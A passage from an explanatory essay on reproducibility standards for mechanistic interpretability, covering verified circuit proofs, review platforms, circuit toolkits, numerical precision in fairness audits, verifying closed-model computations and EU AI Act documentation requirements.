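The last property covers infinitely many changes, so testing examples could not establish it. The proof relies on the output scores being linear in the final residual stream in this network. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the output vectors for the right and wrong marks, a change of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate can reduce the right mark's lead by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|u_{1,i}-u_{2,i}|$. The network still chooses the right mark whenever the lead is larger than that. This sets a limit on $\epsilon$ for each prompt, and the lowest limit across the 1,280 prompts was just over 0.015.

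These proofs apply to a network that Somani modified for the purpose. He started from a model the size of GPT-2 small with components that are easier to verify, and trained it further to remove its layer normalisation. He then replaced attention heads with short programs that select tokens by fixed rules, and adjusted only the weights attached to those programs. He had first searched for an exact circuit in the usual way. A 17-edge circuit for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and a similar circuit for brackets was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.

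Even the modified network can reach the answer without the verified circuit. With both of the program heads that Somani had installed removed, the full network still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. The same backup was present before he installed them. The proof that each edge is necessary therefore applies only inside the circuit, where everything else is set to zero. As with heads A and B, disabling the circuit's attention head would leave the behaviour mostly intact.

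This guarantee fixes the network, the list of prompts, the two possible answers and the use of zero ablation, with no random variation in the prompts. The proof covers every case within those limits. It does not extend to other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. A third party could use published digital fingerprints to confirm that it has the same prompts, then rerun the verification, which took 67 seconds. Because the verifier uses exact fractions, a correct rerun should give the same result, with no numerical tolerance. The proof would help an auditor of a deployed model only if the developer had deployed the modified network.

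## What a reproducibility standard would have to require

Researchers who want to recompute another team's circuit need details that papers often leave out. Jacopin, for example, had to try eight steering strengths because the original paper on rhyme planning gave none. A standard could require analysts to report such details. It could also prescribe their methods, but that is more controversial.

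### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues want review of interpretability claims to continue after publication. Their approach combines a shared platform for replications and corrections, guidelines that researchers would develop from discussions on the platform, and tools that trace each claim to its evidence.

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit shows why a reproducibility standard could help. A researcher retested it with a different method, causal scrubbing, and reported in a forum comment that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the paper would not know about the retest or the open question of what it means.

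Tracing would link a claim to a particular plot or experiment, whereas a citation usually points to a whole paper. The claim that 26 heads perform IOI depends partly on the 87% faithfulness score, which depends on the type of ablation and the order of averaging. If someone found a fault in the score, the software would lower the rating of every claim that relies on the score and alert the people following those claims. Lan's team suggests calculating the ratings with probabilistic soft logic, in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1 and weighted rules connect them. Researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, so the team would let them keep competing versions of the links and treat the ratings only as suggestions. The platform does not yet have the active users it would need.

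### Why passing a checklist is not proof

Lan's team illustrates an audit with an imaginary model that decides whether a patient's symptoms are urgent. The auditors repeat a patching study with new seeds and equivalent prompts, and get similar effects. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare "urgent" with a non-urgent label, several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so the study's conclusion was wrong even though its results were reproducible.

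Suppose patching a component raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "routine" from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers those of irrelevant words. Measured by the probability of "urgent", the effect is a gain of 15 percentage points, but the logit difference between the two labels stays at zero.

The team recommends the logit difference for this study, but that metric can mislead too. If the probabilities of the two tokens being compared both fell from 0.30 to 0.01, the logit difference would still be zero, although the model would now almost always write something else. Replacing one metric with the other in a guideline would only change which errors go unnoticed. Reporting both tokens' probabilities would reveal either problem.

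Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and their own demonstration has this weakness. They asked a language model whether a written explanation of a toy IOI circuit contained evidence for each item on a list, such as sufficiency, necessity and comparison with null baselines. The explanation satisfied most items, but it lacked evidence from multiple initialisations and did not explore ties during pruning.

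The missing test of ties is important because when either of two heads would serve equally well, an analyst who prunes one should report this. But the tool evaluates only the written explanation, so a text could pass by describing a check that the analyst did badly or never ran. "Multiple initialisations" is also ambiguous. It could mean restarting the search, which tests the circuit, or retraining the network, which produces a different network that may not have the same circuit.

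### A common format for circuits

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that offers 13 discovery methods and saves every result in the same format. Each file records the model, task, method and settings, along with a score for every component, so a second analyst can apply a different cut-off without repeating the search.

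The library tests a circuit in six ways: patching, ablation, repeated searches on new samples, altered prompts, comparison with circuits of equal size, and transfer to a related task. An experiment on refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct shows why one test is not enough. The team found a circuit that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. When they gave the rest of the network its activations from harmless requests, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference in refusal. When they set those activations to zero instead, the model's preference for refusing fell below its level on harmless requests. An auditor who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the circuit could refuse on its own.

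The tests still need careful interpretation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CD-T method produced a circuit that scored 0.89 for patching and 1.00 for ablation, yet none of its 15 highest-ranked components was among the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from the original IOI circuit. They present this as a faithful circuit with different components, but the circuit they tested keeps about 70% of the network, or roughly 109 of its 156 components, so it could still contain many of the original heads at lower ranks.

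Circuit size also affects their stability results. Across six model families, circuits from three samples had average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92. Two random sets that each contain 70% of the components would already overlap by about

$$\frac{0.7^2}{2(0.7)-0.7^2}=0.54.$$

Two random circuits that each contain 90% of the network have an expected overlap of 0.82, so a standard that required an overlap of 0.8 without limiting circuit size would accept them.

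### Whether it is too early for a standard

A standard adopted too soon could commit researchers to a poor method. If they had made the original IOI test compulsory in 2022, their scores would be easier to compare, but they would all have ablated whole heads and left the connections between them untested. If zero ablation had been the required reference, three methods would have counted as wrong on the Tracr model, although they recovered the correct circuit for the ablation they used.

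Even a sensible default may suit only some purposes. CircuitKIT recommends EAP-IG. In one experiment, the team used different methods to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, then tested the pruned model on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 57% of its original accuracy with EAP-IG, 98.6% with IBCircuit, and 52% with random removal. The experiment used one seed and one task, and pruning a model is different from explaining it. But a standard that required EAP-IG because it gives faithful circuits would have left anyone pruning the model for this task with a much less accurate one than IBCircuit produced.

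Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would reveal disagreements, and that the field will become harder to organise as it grows. They expect general techniques such as activation patching to remain in use even as particular methods change. They want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and say nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

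This reply is more convincing for reporting rules than for rules about method. They cite the precedent of MIAME, which lists the minimum information that biologists should report about microarray experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them. A comparable rule for circuits would require analysts to name their ablation but let them choose it, so they could switch if a better one appeared. Requiring a particular ablation would make analysts agree more often even if it was a bad choice. Agreement might still be low, since most pairs of specifications in Mahale's study disagreed even when they shared the most influential setting.

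### A record for one IOI claim

Suppose an analyst claims that 200 edges in GPT-2 small are enough to perform indirect object identification (IOI). The following record uses invented settings and results to show what a second party would need to reproduce that finding.

| Item | Entry | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-2 small, with a digital fingerprint of the file | The second party tests another version |
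| Graph | 32,491 edges, with separate query, key and value inputs | The edge lists do not correspond |
| Prompts | 1,500 for the search and 1,500 for testing, all published, with equal shares of 15 templates and both name orders | A different mixture changes the averages |
| Corruption | The same sentence with three unrelated names | The scores measure different information |
| Discovery method | EAP-IG with five steps, using the logit difference | The edges have different scores |
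| Threshold | The 200 highest absolute scores, with ties broken by edge number | The circuits differ in size |
| Ablation | Every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt, at all token positions | The same circuit gets another faithfulness score |
| Test metric | Share of test prompts on which the circuit and the full network choose the same name | The parties compare different quantities |
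| Code and seeds | Exact code version, libraries, processor, numerical precision and every random seed | A rerun differs for unknown reasons |
| Claim | "With all other edges ablated, these 200 edges choose the network's answer on at least 85% of prompts" | The analyst can reinterpret the result |
| Tolerance | A second circuit must choose the same name as the first on at least 90% of test prompts; edge overlap is reported but does not decide | Each party can choose a favourable comparison |
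| Null baselines | 1,000 random circuits with the same size and component types, and the same search on an unrelated task | The score has no reference point |
| Specifications tried | All 20, including the failures | The published result may be a lucky one |

A second party cannot start a replication without the weights, so she will notice if they are missing. She is less likely to notice a missing detail that she can fill in with a reasonable guess. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale. His threshold depended on the chosen metric, so it could admit ten edges or 10,000. Someone who guessed the ablation wrongly might get a circuit of a very different size and conclude that the original claim was wrong. Fixing the circuit at 200 edges would prevent the difference in size, but the choice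 of edges could still change.

Analysts can word a claim so that conflicting results sound alike. The most common statement in Mahale's study, from 41% of specifications, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it mainly in late layers. An analyst who chose the wording after seeing these results might describe both as "processing distributed between early and late layers" and report agreement. Mahale's rules prevented this by fixing the wording in advance.

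The record must also include the tolerance used to decide the outcome. A tolerance on answers, like the one in the table, is appropriate for testing the claim that a small circuit can do the task. Testing whether these particular connections do it would require a tolerance on edges or a test that removes those connections.

Leaving out the specifications tried can defeat a second party even when everything else is complete. Suppose an analyst tries 20 specifications, and the circuit from each would match the network on 82% of all possible prompts. She tests each circuit on its own sample of 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of

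$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{100}}=0.038.$$

The best of 20 independent scores averages about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the analyst can expect to publish about 89%. Someone who follows the published specification exactly but draws many new prompts should get about 82%, and the replication would fail a five-point tolerance. Rerunning the original prompts would give 89% again and hide the inflation. The analyst can avoid this inflation by testing only the chosen circuit on prompts she has kept aside. With the complete list, a reader can also apply Mahale's modal-share rule.

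Mahale's study nearly provides such a record. Each reported number can be traced to a configuration, a seed and a description of the software environment. A script recalculates the main results from the raw data, and all 36 of its checks passed. A single author can therefore keep a detailed record for a small model. The record lets others see what he did, although they may still disagree with his choices.

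### The same weights on different machines

Even with a complete specification, two computers can give different numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations, and processors may order or round them differently.

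In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) studied how the number formats, rounding and order of operations that a machine uses affect fairness audits, which compare how often a model selects people from different groups. They changed these settings, which they call the execution contract, while keeping the model, data and decision threshold fixed. One of their tests covered 204,204 decisions by a language model with four billion parameters.

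Strict 32-bit arithmetic on three processors gave the same decisions as a 64-bit reference. A faster mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs to matrix multiplications more coarsely, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only about 22 of these changes occurred on both. Serving the model with 8-bit numbers changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%. That setup also used different software and rounded the weights, so the arithmetic may not explain the whole change.

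Numerical error can change a decision only if it is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold, and the same is true for an edge near a circuit's cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.0500 and the error is at most 0.0001, only edges with scores between 0.0499 and 0.0501 can enter or leave the circuit. If two edges leave and two others enter, the overlap between the two 200-edge circuits is still 198/202, or 0.98. In the earlier example with edges P and Q, sampling 100 prompts gave a standard error of 0.0025, 25 times this numerical error.

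ACDC may be more sensitive because its deletions depend on one another. Zhang and Chu did not study circuits, so researchers would have to measure ACDC's sensitivity directly, for example by running it with identical settings on several processors.

Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor list the acceptable execution contracts before scoring, run each one twice, and report the resulting range separately from sampling uncertainty. Keeping a full record is difficult even for them, since their definition requires the version of the library that supplies the low-level calculations and none of their runs recorded it.

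A circuit record could use a narrow tolerance when someone reruns the same specification and only the machine has changed, and a wider one when a second analyst uses new prompts or another method. Without the narrow tolerance, a software fault could go unnoticed because its effect is smaller than the differences analysts normally accept. For example, the shift in one of Jacopin's probabilities after a software update would have failed a narrow tolerance and prompted him to look for the cause.

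The narrow tolerance also depends on the number format. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a system that checks whether a cloud company ran a model as agreed. The system recomputes part of the work and accepts small numerical differences. With a common 16-bit format, honest recomputations of a model's activations differed so much that an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. With 32-bit numbers, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. This study did not involve circuits either, but an auditor recomputing patching scores would face the same choice of format.

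### Checking a model that outsiders cannot open

Anyone can repeat the IOI search because the weights of GPT-2 small are public. For a closed model, an outsider can usually only send prompts and read the answers. She could check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a couplet with "rabbit", but she could not patch the activations that supposedly represent the planned rhyme. Publishing the transcoder alone would not help much, because it needs the model's activations as input.

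If the model's weights are public but the transcoder is not, outsiders can still test claims about attention heads and MLP blocks. To test a claim about features, they would have to train their own transcoder, which may learn different features. A replication could then fail because of the new transcoder, even if the original claim is correct.

Companies also use interpretability in documents about closed models. Lan and colleagues cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on that model, as an example of steering in practice. Steering changes a model's activations, so readers without access to the weights cannot repeat such an experiment. The experiment also tests the effect of a particular intervention, which is different from identifying a circuit.

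Jin's system suggests how an outsider might check computations without seeing the weights:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
2. As the model runs, the company stores the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers and sends fingerprints of them to the client.
3. The client then chooses which groups of layers to check.
4. A protected area of the company's processor recomputes those layers and tells the client whether the results match. The weights never leave it.

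The company has to send the fingerprints before it knows which blocks of work the client will check. If it falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checked ten at random, the client would have about a 65% chance of finding a falsified one. Recording the evidence made fine-tuning two language models 11% to 36% slower, depending on the model and settings.

In principle, an auditor could extend this to activation patching, since a patched run is an ordinary run with one activation replaced. The system already checks gradients during fine-tuning, and methods such as EAP need gradients too. But nobody has shown that the approach works for a circuit search, which may involve thousands of interventions. It would also verify only the calculation, so a company could still compute every score correctly on prompts it had chosen to make the circuit look good.

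The auditor therefore needs to choose the prompts and specifications herself. Zhang and Chu make a similar point about numerical settings, that an audit covers only the company's choices if the company alone decides what to test. An evaluator working inside the company could avoid the technical obstacles by running the search directly, but she would need access to activations, gradients and any transcoder, not just permission to query the finished model. She would also need permission to publish a failed replication so that others could use it.

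### What the EU AI Act asks for

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. Mahale quotes two points from the text as amended in 2026. Point 2(b) requires providers to describe the general logic behind the system and its algorithms, and point 2(e) requires them to assess the technical measures that people need to interpret the system's outputs. Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

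According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendments give providers more time to prepare by delaying the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

None of these provisions mentions circuits. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the documentation, but a provider could also describe a system's general logic through its inputs, design and decision rules. Lan and colleagues observe that regulations typically specify what an explanation should achieve but not which method to use. They cite a 2023 circular in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender who refuses credit because of someone's spending must identify the specific behaviour responsible, a requirement that a list of attention heads would not meet.

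A circuit could still support a legal explanation, for instance by helping a provider check whether an applicant's sex affects a decision. If the provider includes the circuit in its documentation, a reader has good reason to ask for a record like the one above. But Mahale only proposes that a given share of specifications must agree, and the provisions he quotes set no such threshold. His results may also discourage providers from relying on circuits, since even his simplest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, changed in 39.5% of pairs of specifications.
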